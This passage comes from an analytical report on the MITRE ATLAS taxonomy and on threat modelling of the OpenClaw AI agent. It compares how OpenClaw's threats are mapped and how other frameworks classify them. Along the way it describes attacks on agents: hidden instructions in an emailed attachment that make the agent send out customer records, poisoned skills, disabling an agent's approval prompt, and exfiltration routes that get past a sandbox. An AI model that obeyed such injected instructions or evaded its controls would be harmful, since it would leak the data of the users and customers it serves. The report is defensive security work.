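| Its sub-technique for journals and conference papers | Feasible |
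| Its sub-technique for papers not yet reviewed | Demonstrated |
| Its sub-technique for technical blogs | Feasible |
| Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis (AML.T0001) | Demonstrated |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) | Realized |
| Its sub-technique for datasets | Demonstrated |

Someone who checks only the parent technique can overestimate the evidence for the particular form that concerns them. The "feasible" label for technical blogs is also a little strange, since attackers surely read company blogs and no lab test is needed to show that they can. The label makes sense only as a description of what MITRE has on record, not as an estimate of what attackers are doing.

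The biggest practical weakness is that the maturity label is easy to lose. OpenClaw's threat model cites ATLAS techniques by ID and name but omits their maturity. Any chart that gives each technique one square also loses the label, so a method that attackers use against real victims looks the same as one from an academic paper. Teams that copy ATLAS IDs into their own documents should also copy the label and its date.

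### The rapid response to OpenClaw

Even a monthly release can be slow when a product becomes popular within weeks. MITRE therefore created a faster route, the rapid response report, and used it for the first time on OpenClaw. MITRE dated the report 9 February 2026, about two weeks after the earliest of the four cases:

| Case | Date MITRE gives | Days until the report |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control pages (AML.CS0048) | 25 January | 15 |
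| Poisoned skill (AML.CS0049) | 26 January | 14 |
| One-click attack (AML.CS0050) | 1 February | 8 |
| HiddenLayer's web page (AML.CS0051) | 3 February | 6 |

MITRE could work this quickly because researchers had already publicly described their own attacks, so it did not have to find victims or reconstruct what an intruder had done. Under ATT&CK's rules, none of the four would have counted as evidence for a new technique.

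OpenClaw was slightly faster. Its threat model is dated 4 February, and the first entry, T-RECON-001, lists searches on Shodan, the method Jamieson O'Reilly had used to find the exposed control pages. The same update named O'Reilly as head of security and trust at OpenClaw. Bringing in the researcher who revealed the problem gave the project a very direct way to add the threat to its model.

MITRE's report has some signs of haste. It announces seven new techniques but does not mark them in its table, which has 14 entries. At least seven of the 14 were not new:

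- MITRE had added five of them in September 2025, including AI Agent Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration.
- Prompt injection was older still.
- OpenClaw's threat model had cited the sub-technique for compromised AI software five days earlier.

The other seven are:

- Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application
- Drive-by Compromise
- AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model
- User Execution: Malicious Link
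- Escape to Host
- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting
- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation

The match between the numbers is probably a coincidence. Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) has a lower number than the agent techniques from September 2025, so it is probably older. MITRE may have counted techniques that appear in the case studies but not in the table. Escape to Host (AML.T0105) is a strong candidate for a new entry because of its high number. It was new only to ATLAS, since ATT&CK had covered escapes from isolated environments for years.

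The table in the February report also gives technique names without IDs, which makes renamed techniques harder to find. Its "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" is apparently the technique that ATLAS now calls Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093).

MITRE wrote that defences were "still under investigation" for three of the 14 entries. That gap seems acceptable in a warning published within a week or two, since people running OpenClaw could at least learn which settings and tools attackers would target. A rapid report works well as an alert but is less suitable as a source for a project's permanent mappings, which can wait for the next monthly release.

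### Has ATLAS grown because attacks have?

ATLAS has more than tripled in size in five years. The figures for the first three dates below come from MITRE's release notes, including those from 2021 and September 2025.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |

By July 2026, the data contained 101 techniques. MITRE had added 36 techniques in the first 51 months and 35 in the next 10, about five times the earlier rate. About half of those 35 came within two months. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives a count of 84 for November 2025, up 18 from September.

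Some of this growth reflects new attacks, but MITRE can also lengthen the list by dividing an existing technique or by bringing one over from ATT&CK. MITRE listed all 15 additions in the September 2025 release. Seven were new techniques, and seven were sub-techniques that described those techniques in more detail. The last, triggered prompt injection, was a sub-technique of one that ATLAS already had. The 15 additions therefore amount to seven new techniques and one new variant.

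Whether those seven describe new attacks is partly a matter of judgement. AI Agent Context Poisoning clearly does, because an attacker cannot plant false memories in a system that has no memory. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is less clear. ATLAS already had a technique called LLM Plugin Compromise, which MITRE renamed AI Agent Tool Invocation in the same release. MITRE could have left data theft through an agent's tools under that technique, but gave it a separate entry because the attacker's goal is different. The three sub-techniques of AI Agent Tool Poisoning from July 2026 are more clearly finer divisions of one attack.

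Some additions to ATLAS are imported from ATT&CK, which has long listed Drive-by Compromise and Escape to Host under the same names. Including them in ATLAS shows that attackers can use these old methods against AI systems.

A rough comparison with the number of case studies suggests that most of the growth in ATLAS between June 2021 and September 2025 probably came from new material. Over that period, the number of case studies rose by a factor of 2.5, techniques by 2.2 and sub-techniques by 2.7. If MITRE had mainly been splitting existing material, techniques and sub-techniques should have grown much faster than case studies. But a case study can be a researcher's exercise, and more researchers were attacking AI systems in 2025 than in 2021, so the growth of ATLAS is better evidence of how much people have learned about attacks than of how many attacks there are.

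It also shows which products researchers chose to examine. MITRE developed the September 2025 additions with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs reports that many techniques from the company's own catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix, went directly into ATLAS. Zenity also supplied a case study about Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which an outsider gets the assistant to give an employee false bank details for a supplier. Zenity's techniques describe attacks that work, but a company has most reason to study the threats its product can stop, so a catalogue that relies on such contributions may cover some threats better than others.

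### Who pays, and who has a say

Much of the recent work on ATLAS came from the Secure AI project, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Member organisations fund the centre and take part in its research. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. They also credit it with the maturity filter and with helping on the OpenClaw report. The project also began work on scripts that let a company rehearse attacks on its own chatbots. The centre says it plans to extend ATLAS to more kinds of AI-enabled systems.

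Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations:

| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Banks | Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Standard Chartered |
| Security companies | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
| Technology, consulting and telecoms | Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Sopra Steria, Verizon Business |
| Other industries | HCA Healthcare, Siemens |

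Most of these companies use AI systems or protect them for others. The list includes Microsoft but no other leading American model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. One advantage is that the companies whose products appear in the case studies have little say over those studies. But the missing developers probably see more attempted attacks on models than anyone else, and ATLAS depends on what they decide to publish.

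ATT&CK has had an advisory council since 25 February 2026. Its 12 members advise on strategy, content, quality standards and the programme's long-term survival (MITRE, 2026). MITRE calls the council independent, although two members are MITRE's chief technology officer and the head of ATT&CK. The other ten come from CISA, Purdue University and eight companies. Four of those companies (Microsoft, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and HCA Healthcare) were also members of the Secure AI project, so a fairly small group advises on both catalogues.

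The council is advisory and has no governing authority. It can do little more than warn MITRE about a bad decision and make MITRE explain itself. Its members could have objected to the reuse of TA0005 for Stealth, for example, but MITRE would have been free to go ahead.

NIST gives outsiders a more formal role. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a new index for attacks on agentic systems. Anyone can comment on the complete draft until 18 December. Critics can therefore see a change before it takes effect, which an ATT&CK user who disliked the new tactics would have valued. The procedure is too slow for a warning that has to appear within a week.

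### Depending on MITRE

According to MITRE's announcement of the council, more than 80% of North American organisations in a 2022 survey called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations. They all depend on MITRE alone to admit techniques, assign IDs and publish the data.

A catalogue with one operator can stop for reasons unrelated to its quality. MITRE runs CVE, the list of software flaws behind identifiers such as CVE-2026-25253, under a contract with the American government. In April 2025 that contract was about to run out, and security teams around the world faced the prospect of new flaws without identifiers. SecurityWeek reported that CISA then exercised the contract's option period, and the work continued. ATT&CK and ATLAS have different arrangements, and Secure AI's members give ATLAS some support from outside government, but MITRE still operates both.

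If MITRE stopped maintaining ATLAS, the existing entries would survive. MITRE publishes the data in a public repository, along with scripts for customising and expanding it, and by November 2025 other users had made 23 copies. Any of these copies could keep the old IDs working. Agreeing on new IDs would be harder, since people accept AML.T0105 as the ID for Escape to Host only because MITRE assigned it. If two groups continued the catalogue separately, each could assign the next free number to a different attack, and anyone citing that number in a threat model would have to specify which group's catalogue they meant.

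## How does a project's threat model stay in step with the taxonomy it uses?

When someone maps a threat to a taxonomy entry, they compare the threat with the entry's definition at that time. Mapping drift occurs when a later change to the taxonomy makes the mapping wrong, even though nobody has edited the mapping.

In March 2022, MITRE listed Evade ML Model (AML.T0015) in ATLAS under Defense Evasion and Impact. Its case study of fraudsters who got past a tax system's face recognition (AML.CS0004) recorded that step under Impact. By July 2026, MITRE had added the technique to Initial Access and moved the fraudsters' step there. A team that had copied the Impact label in 2022 would still have a valid ID, but would be classifying a way into the system as damage done at the end of an attack.

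Most kinds of drift leave the mapping looking valid:

| What changed | Example | Does the ID still work? |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE retired the entry | T1562, revoked in ATT&CK v19 | No |
| MITRE changed the entry's meaning or tactic | TA0005, now Stealth | Yes |
| MITRE added an entry that fits better | New ATLAS techniques for agents | Yes |
| The project changed its own system | New checks on OpenClaw's skill marketplace | Yes |

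Catalogues are updated at different rates. ATLAS now comes out monthly, so a team that reviews its mappings every January could be twelve releases behind on it and two major releases behind on ATT&CK.

### Auditing OpenClaw's mapping to ATLAS

OpenClaw's mapping table links its 22 threats to nine ATLAS IDs but doesn't record which version of ATLAS the maintainers used, so readers can separate drift from mistakes only by comparing dates. The threat model is from 4 February 2026, and the maintainers could have used any technique MITRE had published by then. A mismatch is drift if MITRE published the better technique only after that date.

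The table below compares the nine lines with the July 2026 data in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) and with earlier releases.

| OpenClaw's mapping | Threats | Assessment | Closer ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0006, Active Scanning | Both RECON threats | Fits | |
| AML.T0009, Collection | All three EXFIL threats | Error | AML.T0086 for T-EXFIL-001, AML.T0083 for T-EXFIL-003 |
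| AML.T0010.001, AI software supply chain | Both threats from malicious skills (T-PERSIST-001 and T-PERSIST-002) | Drift | AML.T0110 |
| AML.T0010.002, data supply chain | T-PERSIST-003 | Error | AML.T0081 |
| AML.T0031, Erode AI Model Integrity | All three IMPACT threats | Error for two, defensible for T-IMPACT-003 | AML.T0053 for T-IMPACT-001, AML.T0034 for T-IMPACT-002 |
| AML.T0040, AI Model Inference API Access | All ACCESS and DISC threats | Defensible but loose | AML.T0012 for T-ACCESS-003 |
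| AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data | T-EXEC-004, both EVADE threats | Error for T-EXEC-004, defensible for the others | AML.T0015 for T-EVADE-001 |
| AML.T0051.000, direct prompt injection | T-EXEC-001, T-EXEC-003 | Fits | |
| AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | T-EXEC-002 | Fits | |

The clearest error is AML.T0009, which is probably a typo for AML.TA0009, the ID of the Collection tactic. OpenClaw's maintainers give the tactic's ID correctly elsewhere on the same page. The July 2026 data has no technique with the ID AML.T0009, and MITRE has apparently never had a technique called Collection. None of the 33 techniques in the March 2022 data has that name.

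Restoring the missing letter would make the ID valid, but it would add little because the threats are already grouped by tactic. The mapping should add a technique. The obvious technique for T-EXFIL-001, in which the agent sends data to the attacker, is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086). For T-EXFIL-003, in which a skill reads credentials from configuration files, it is Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083). MITRE added both in September 2025, more than four months before OpenClaw published its model.

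The three Impact threats are running commands, using up the victim's API credits and sending offensive messages. OpenClaw maps them all to Erode AI Model Integrity, which MITRE defined in 2022 as degrading a model's performance so that people lose confidence in it. Using up someone's credits doesn't affect the model's performance. Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) describes that attack almost exactly and was already in ATLAS in March 2022, so later changes to ATLAS can't explain the choice.

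Erode ML Model Integrity is easier to justify for the offensive messages, because MITRE itself used it for the chatbot Tay, which users taught to post racist language. The comparison is imperfect because Tay had learned the behaviour, whereas an attacker could get OpenClaw to send one offensive message without any lasting change. Still, a maintainer who had read the Tay case could reasonably have chosen the same technique.

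Tay also supports the loose use of AML.T0040, because MITRE recorded ordinary conversations with Tay under this technique. On that reading, anyone who manages to talk to OpenClaw has gained access to its model. This includes someone who imitates an approved sender or steals a token, although the definition refers to legitimate access to a model's inference API, which seems wrong for these cases. Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) is still closer for the stolen token, since it covers the abuse of existing credentials, including API keys.

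The mapping for configuration tampering (T-PERSIST-003) is a simpler mistake. OpenClaw maps this threat to the supply-chain technique for data, which covers threats such as poisoned datasets and dishonest labelling services. Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) fits better and had been available since September 2025. MITRE used it for two of its four OpenClaw cases.

Only the mapping for malicious skills has clearly drifted from ATLAS. OpenClaw's original choice was sound, since MITRE used the same supply-chain technique for compromised AI software in its own OpenClaw report in February. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* dates a more specific technique, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, to ATLAS version 5.4.0, released later that month. AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) is probably even newer, because its number is higher than those of the February additions. It is also under Persistence, where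 OpenClaw lists these threats. The maintainers could now replace the old technique with the new one or list both.

The mapping of moderation bypass to ATLAS's Craft Adversarial Data has become more accurate without anyone changing it. Craft Adversarial Data means altering an input so that a model responds as the attacker wants. In February, ClawHub's moderation looked for fixed patterns, so a skill that got past it hadn't fooled a model. OpenClaw has since added a review by a language model, and a skill written to fool that reviewer fits the definition. Approval bypass (T-EXEC-004) still doesn't fit, because the attacker disguises a command to get past an approval check that isn't a model. ATLAS may have no close match for this threat, and writing "none" in the table would be more informative than a poor match.

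Apart from prompt injection and the invalid ID, the six lines in OpenClaw's table all use techniques that ATLAS had by March 2022, when its cases were about systems such as malware detectors and face recognition. But the names in the table are newer, with "AI" where MITRE originally wrote "ML", a change MITRE had made to its tactic names by April 2025. The maintainers may have worked from a list published between then and September 2025, or they may have had the current list and overlooked the agent techniques. A version number beside the table would have shown which list they used.

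MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* mapped incidents involving the same product in the same week. Of the 14 entries in the February report, only prompt injection and compromised AI software also appear in OpenClaw's table. Some difference is natural because MITRE was labelling four attacks and OpenClaw 22 threats. But the maintainers could easily have checked their table against MITRE's, and the small overlap suggests that having a second person review the mapping would have helped more than updating it.

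### ATLAS's links to ATT&CK

ATLAS has drifted from ATT&CK in a similar way. MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), the release notes for the launch of ATLAS, lists version 9 of ATT&CK for corporate networks as the source of its 14 imported tactics, so readers could look up what a tactic meant in that version. MITRE's *March 2022* (2022) records that the imported entries had received ATLAS IDs and new descriptions for machine learning. From that point, the two catalogues could change separately.

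In the July 2026 data, MITRE links each of these tactics to its ATT&CK counterpart by ID and web address, but doesn't specify a version. The link from Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) goes to TA0005, whose page has been about Stealth since 28 April 2026.

ATLAS's Defense Evasion and ATT&CK's Stealth are not equivalent. Defense Evasion also covers turning off an agent's approval prompt, as in the one-click attack on OpenClaw, which is closer to Defense Impairment (TA0112) under MITRE's current ATT&CK definitions. A company that used the links to convert ATLAS labels into ATT&CK labels would report the disabled approval prompt as Stealth.

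MITRE last edited the ATLAS tactic in April 2025, a year before the split. It edited some of the technique records on 27 May 2026, a month after the split, but did not change the tactic's link. MITRE releases ATLAS monthly, so it may have corrected the link in a release after July.

A correction is somewhat complicated because each record has room for only one ATT&CK counterpart. MITRE could change the format to allow two, or split its own tactic as it did in ATT&CK. It would be quicker to link to an earlier version of the ATT&CK website. MITRE keeps these online, including v18.1, which was current until the day before the split. That link would give readers the definition MITRE had in mind, but on a retired page. Two current links would be more helpful for most users.

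### Updating a mapping

The work can be divided into six steps. Programs can do most of the searching, but people have to make the decisions about meaning.

| Step | Can a program do it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the taxonomy version with each mapping | Yes |
| 2. List what has changed since that version | Yes |
| 3. Replace retired IDs, using the crosswalk | Yes, if there is exactly one replacement |
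| 4. Review entries that MITRE split or redefined | No, but it can find them |
| 5. Test for dead and mismatched IDs | Yes |
| 6. Look for new entries that fit better | Only to suggest candidates |

A complete record of one mapping could be as short as "T-PERSIST-003: AML.T0081 (Modify AI Agent Configuration), ATLAS 2026.07, reviewed December 2026". The July 2026 ATLAS file has the version 2026.07 but also a "format-version" of 6.0.0, which describes only how the file is organised. Earlier releases had versions such as 5.0.0, so someone could easily mistake 6.0.0 for the next release.

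Some projects save a copy of the whole taxonomy. One public repository of detection rules contains a copy of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS), marked version 5.1.0. This preserves the exact definitions used to write the rules, but tests against them will keep passing until someone replaces the copy, no matter how much ATLAS changes.

A team can list the changes in ATT&CK using the machine-readable changelogs that MITRE publishes. Each changelog covers the change from one release to the next, such as v19.2 to v20.0 or v20.0 to v20.1, so a team that has skipped several releases has to work through them in order. ATT&CK Sync, a free tool from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, avoids this by comparing any two versions the user selects.

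*Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes how the centre built the tool into its Mappings Editor. A user uploads a file of mappings and chooses the new ATT&CK version. The editor flags every mapping whose ATT&CK entry has changed, and a side panel shows changes to the entry's ID, name, description or mitigations. The user then decides how to handle each flagged mapping and marks it as reviewed.

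Many flagged changes need no action. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Data Components* compares the v18 and v19 records of what defenders can monitor. In one record, the only change besides the date is from "azure:signinLogs" to "azure:signinlogs". A team can save a lot of time by first checking changes to IDs, names, tactics and descriptions.

ATLAS users have less help. MITRE's ATLAS team has a copy of ATT&CK Sync in its GitHub account, but the description there still refers only to ATT&CK. For now, a project can write a short script that compares two ATLAS files and lists the IDs that have been added, removed or changed. The script shouldn't rely on the "modified" dates, because the first technique records in the 2026.07 file all have the same date in May 2026, even though MITRE created them in 2021. It also has to read two layouts, because version 5.1.0 stores tactics inside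 a matrix and version 2026.07 puts them in their own section.

The next step is **replacing retired IDs**. Elastic's guide to ATT&CK v19 starts with rules that refer to T1562, because their replacement IDs are known. Elastic's software flags the affected rules and marks each outdated ID in the rule editor.

The remaining Defense Evasion rules need human review because the software can find them but can't reclassify them from the old label. For each one, Elastic tells customers to decide whether the behaviour avoids detection or disables a control, and to consider whether it now belongs under another tactic.

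In *June 4th, 2026* (2026), the security company Sumo Logic updated the ATT&CK labels on 89 detection rules, 37 days after MITRE released v19. Two of the rules concern Anthropic's Claude. "Claude Compliance API Logging Disabled" fits Defense Impairment well, because the attacker has turned off a source of evidence. "Claude Organization IP Restriction Deleted" is less obvious, because removing a restriction on where people can connect from weakens a defence, but the attacker's immediate goal could also be to get in from a new location.

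Sumo Logic names the rules it changed but doesn't give their old and new labels, so a customer whose reports depend on those labels has to open the rules to see how each one changed. A list of the rules with their old and new labels would have saved every customer that work. The rule IDs, at least, didn't have to change with the tactic, because they consist of a type and a serial number, as in MATCH-S01155.

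Automatic tests are most useful if they run both when someone edits the threat model and when a new taxonomy release comes out. The simplest test checks that every ID exists and that MITRE hasn't revoked or deprecated it. For OpenClaw, this would catch only AML.T0009. It would miss the poor match between resource exhaustion and AML.T0031, because AML.T0031 is a real technique.

A second test should compare the name given for each ID with its name in ATLAS. grokify's *MITRE ATLAS*, a page in another project's documentation, lists AML.T0024 as Prompt Injection, but in ATLAS that ID belongs to Exfiltration via AI Inference API. The page also swaps the names of the tactics AML.TA0000 and AML.TA0001. All three IDs exist, so a test for dead IDs would miss these errors. Name checks produce some false alarms over harmless differences, such as OpenClaw's shortening of "AI Supply Chain Compromise"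 to "Supply Chain".

A program can also check whether each threat's technique belongs to the tactic under which the project lists the threat. For OpenClaw, this check would flag 11 threats. The program should list them as questions for the maintainers and not block an edit, since a project may have good reasons for grouping a threat differently.

OpenClaw's maintainers would not learn from any of these tests that AML.T0081 exists. To find better matches, someone has to read the list of new entries with the project's threats in mind. This is manageable even with monthly releases, because the September 2025 update, a fairly large one, had only 15 additions. MITRE is also developing an AI agent that answers questions about ATLAS and could suggest possible matches. A maintainer would still have to compare the definitions, especially for threats like approval bypass that may have no good match.

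Teams don't have to update every mapping. In its final check, Elastic allows customers to leave some rules on an earlier version of ATT&CK if they do so on purpose. This makes sense for a closed investigation or a published report, where changing the labels would alter the record of what the analysts concluded. But Elastic warns that rules mapped to a deprecated tactic or technique disappear from its coverage chart. A rule can keep detecting attacks while the chart shows a gap, and a manager who relied on the chart might pay for protection the company already had.

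## What does grouping by tactic miss, and do other groupings do better?

Even a complete, up-to-date list of threats sorted by tactic does not show which attack would do the most harm to a particular business, which part of the software an engineer would have to change, or what could go wrong without an attacker. Other ways of sorting threats start from these questions.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw that makes the groupings easy to compare. A developer who runs a small online booking service uses OpenClaw to answer support email. A malicious customer emails an attachment containing hidden instructions, and OpenClaw looks up other customers' records and sends them out.

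| Grouping | Basis | Where this attack belongs |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | The attacker's immediate goal | Initial Access, Execution, Collection, Exfiltration |
| STRIDE | The security property that fails | Mainly information disclosure |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Type of AI system and attacker's objective | Generative AI, privacy |
| OWASP's 2025 list for language models | Rank among ten common risks | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency |
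| MAESTRO | Layer of the system's architecture | Foundation models, agent frameworks |
| MATRA | The asset and the harm to it | Theft of customer data from the database |

Only the last row is Van hamme and colleagues' own classification. The others follow from how each scheme defines its categories.

### STRIDE

STRIDE, an older method from Microsoft, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A developer draws the system's data flows and asks which of these threats could occur at each component or in each exchange between components. Among OpenClaw's threats, imitating an approved sender (T-ACCESS-002) is spoofing, and using up the victim's API credits (T-IMPACT-002) is denial of service.

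None of ATLAS's tactics corresponds to repudiation, which means that someone can deny an action because no record proves it. MITRE does list deleting chat history to hide an attack, under Defense Evasion. But a system's failure to keep proper records in the first place is not an attacker's action, so it doesn't fit under any tactic.

*TRACE* (2026), which compares threat-modelling methods, lists several weaknesses of STRIDE. Large diagrams produce an unmanageable number of threats, the results depend on the quality of the diagram, and the method doesn't rank risks. Its categories also don't account for who is acting or whether anyone authorised the action. This is a serious gap for agents, because a manipulated agent usually takes actions its user has allowed.

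*MCPThreatHive* (2026) criticises STRIDE, ATT&CK and ATLAS for modelling concrete system actions and neglecting attacks on a model's reasoning. The criticism is fair for STRIDE, but ATLAS has entries for prompt injection, false memories and misleading tool descriptions. *AAGATE* (2025) calls STRIDE insufficient for agents and recommends MAESTRO, though AAGATE is itself a platform built on MAESTRO.

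In one study, *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) compared MAESTRO and STRIDE on a Google protocol that lets AI agents shop and pay for their users. They used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats, then ran STRIDE-GPT, which produces STRIDE analyses with a language model, once for each of five system designs. STRIDE-GPT generated 124 threat scenarios, which fully matched 19 of the 48 threats and partly matched 13. It missed the other 16 and found no threats outside the catalogue.

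STRIDE-GPT did worst on accountability failures, missing four of seven, although repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. This suggests that an analyst or a language model can miss a problem even when the framework has a category for it.

However, this result is weak evidence that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE. Aviv and colleagues used their own catalogue as the answer key, so MAESTRO could not score lower than STRIDE. They had also studied the protocol in depth, while STRIDE-GPT had one automated run per design.

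### NIST and OWASP

NIST's taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as a malware detector, from generative AI, such as the model in OpenClaw. It then sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, for example disrupting a service or obtaining private data. The first division lets a team building an agent skip most of the work on fooling image classifiers.

Grouping by the attacker's objective is less useful for choosing defences, because injected instructions can serve several objectives and the developer might block them all in the same way. Aviv and colleagues rejected grouping by the attacker's ultimate goal because it put unrelated flaws together. They also rejected grouping by phase of the attack, because they thought it recorded when something happened and not how it worked. Tactics avoid the first problem better than the second, because they describe immediate goals but still tend to follow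 the phases of an attack.

OWASP's lists are much shorter, so a team with one afternoon for security could reasonably start with them. The 2025 list for language models includes prompt injection, supply-chain flaws and unbounded consumption. It also includes misinformation and excessive agency, which can cause harm without an attacker. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025.

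However, the ranking is general. Unbounded consumption is last in the 2025 list, but an agent that overloads the booking service's database could stop every customer from booking. Van hamme and colleagues give that outage the same top risk score as the theft of customer data.

### MAESTRO, by architectural layer

MAESTRO, a framework from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, divides an AI system into seven layers. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applies it to OpenClaw's code and lists 34 threats in the first six layers. It rates the severity of each threat and gives the relevant source file or directory for most of them.

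| Layer | An example from OpenClaw | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Instructions hidden in uploaded files (LM-004) | High |
| Data operations | Credentials stored without encryption (DO-001) | Critical |
| Agent frameworks | Misuse of the tool that starts sub-agents (AF-002) | High |
| Deployment and infrastructure | A setting that exposes the gateway to the internet (DI-002) | Critical |
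| Evaluation and observability | No detection of unusual behaviour (EO-002) | Medium |
| Security and compliance | A setting that lets anyone message the agent (SC-001) | Critical |
| Agent ecosystem | Malicious plugins (AE-001) | Critical |

Several of these are conditions rather than attacks. For example, EO-002 and EO-003 (the lack of regular safety evaluations) make attacks more likely to succeed. A tactic list has no natural place for them. Huang's format also suits the engineer who has to make the repair. It treats an exposed gateway as a setting to change, whereas OpenClaw's own model lists it as something an attacker searches for (T-RECON-001).

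Grouping by layer also splits up threats. Prompt injection is in the foundation-model layer when it arrives in a message, and in the agent-framework layer when it leads to misuse of a tool. Malicious skills are a critical threat under data operations but a medium one under agent ecosystem, where Huang considers the marketplace that distributes them. To see how one attack unfolds, a reader has to combine entries from different layers. Some labels are also misleading. EO-001 is named "Insufficient Logging", but Huang describes logs that contain too much, including passwords and keys.

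*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 security advisories about OpenClaw both by ten architectural layers and by seven kinds of attack technique. OpenClaw's maintainers could do something similar with little extra work, because their entries already list the affected components.

Another grouping sorts threats by the underlying mistake in the software. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and finds 521 instances of 59 weakness types from CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. Strom and colleagues refer readers to CWE for this kind of work because ATT&CK was never meant to be a full list of ways to attack software.

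### MATRA, from harm back to attack

MATRA starts with what the owner could lose. For the booking service, Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets, including the database, the API credentials and the developer's messaging accounts. The owner rates how bad it would be for each asset to lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This produces a list of nine harmful outcomes, such as "customer records stolen".

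The analyst then draws an attack tree for each outcome. The harm is at the top, the objectives an attacker must achieve are below it, and concrete routes to each objective are at the bottom. To steal the records, the attacker has to both manipulate the model and get the data out. The data could leave through a command-line program, an email, or an image address in a Telegram reply that the app loads automatically.

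Each route gets a likelihood of low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the existing defences. An attacker can choose the easiest route to an objective but must achieve every objective, so:

likelihood of the outcome = the lowest, across objectives, of the highest likelihood among each objective's routes

The analyst combines the likelihood with the impact to get a risk score. For a high-impact outcome, a high likelihood gives a score of 9, a moderate one 6 and a low one 3.

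| Outcome | Source | Default risk | Risk after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | 9 | 9 with a sandbox that has no network access; 3 after adding an email allow-list and output sanitisation |
| Booking platform disrupted | Competitor | 9 | 3 with limits on database queries |
| Booking records corrupted | Model error | 6 | 3 with read-only database access |

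The first row shows why a sandbox may not reduce the likelihood of getting data out. The sandbox blocks the command-line program, but OpenClaw sends email from outside the sandbox, and the Telegram app loads the image on the user's device, so the likelihood stays high for both routes and overall. That overall likelihood falls only when the developer restricts who can receive email and removes suspicious addresses from replies. The likelihood of manipulating the model remains high throughout because the agent's job is to read email from customers.

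OpenClaw's tactic-based model recommends a list of approved web addresses for the page-fetching tool, which would leave the email and image routes open. A tactic list can include all three routes, but its structure doesn't prompt the maintainer to check whether any remain open.

These scores are expert judgements. Van hamme and colleagues did not test how often the attacks succeeded, and a fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that the danger has fallen by two-thirds. They acknowledge that several moderate routes together could be more dangerous than the formula suggests.

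The score for corrupted records also looks too high. The owner rated the impact of accidental corruption moderate and deliberate corruption high, but MATRA uses the highest rating for an outcome, whatever the cause of the outcome. With the accidental rating, the risk would be 4 by default and 2 with read-only access. Read-only access would also stop the agent from making the changes the developer wants. Van hamme and colleagues suggest another control that could be used instead, in which a person approves each change before the database saves it.

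### What a tactic list shows better

MATRA's tree for the stolen records does not cover what the attacker does beforehand or how they stay in the system afterwards. Tactics separate these stages, as in MITRE's breakdown of HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw. In a MATRA analysis, that attack could contribute to several outcomes, including altered security settings and stolen credentials, but the analysis would not record the order of events.

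Analysts can also assign a tactic before they know the attacker's ultimate goal. An analyst who sees an agent reading configuration files can immediately label the behaviour as Discovery or Credential Access. To find the right MATRA tree, the analyst would first have to guess which harm the attacker intended.

The other advantage is that organisations can share the results. "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" means the same to a bank and a hospital, but MATRA's outcomes are specific to one small booking service. MATRA's analysts themselves rely on shared catalogues, including ATLAS and OWASP, to find techniques for their attack trees. The two methods therefore work well in sequence, with a tactic list used first to collect possible attacks and attack trees then built for the few outcomes that would harm the owner most.

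### Objections to grouping by tactic

**It gives no likelihoods.** ATLAS has none, and adding them would be hard. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports 205 test attacks on OpenClaw with each of two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.5. More categories of attack had increased success rates with Kimi-K2.5 than with GPT-5.4 mini. A likelihood in a shared catalogue would therefore be wrong for many users, even those running the same agent.

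A project can measure likelihoods for its own system, and tactics are a convenient way to report them. In those tests, OpenClaw blocked Reconnaissance and Discovery attacks poorly with both models. OpenClaw's maintainers left all four threats they list under these tactics out of the risk matrix. This may be reasonable because learning which tools an agent has does little harm by itself, but the tests suggest that such attacks would often succeed.

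Ratings can also be fairly consistent if the instructions are detailed. Aviv and colleagues asked eight specialists to score threats from their catalogue on 21 factors, then calculated severity levels from the scores. These levels matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. Any of the groupings could use a procedure like this.

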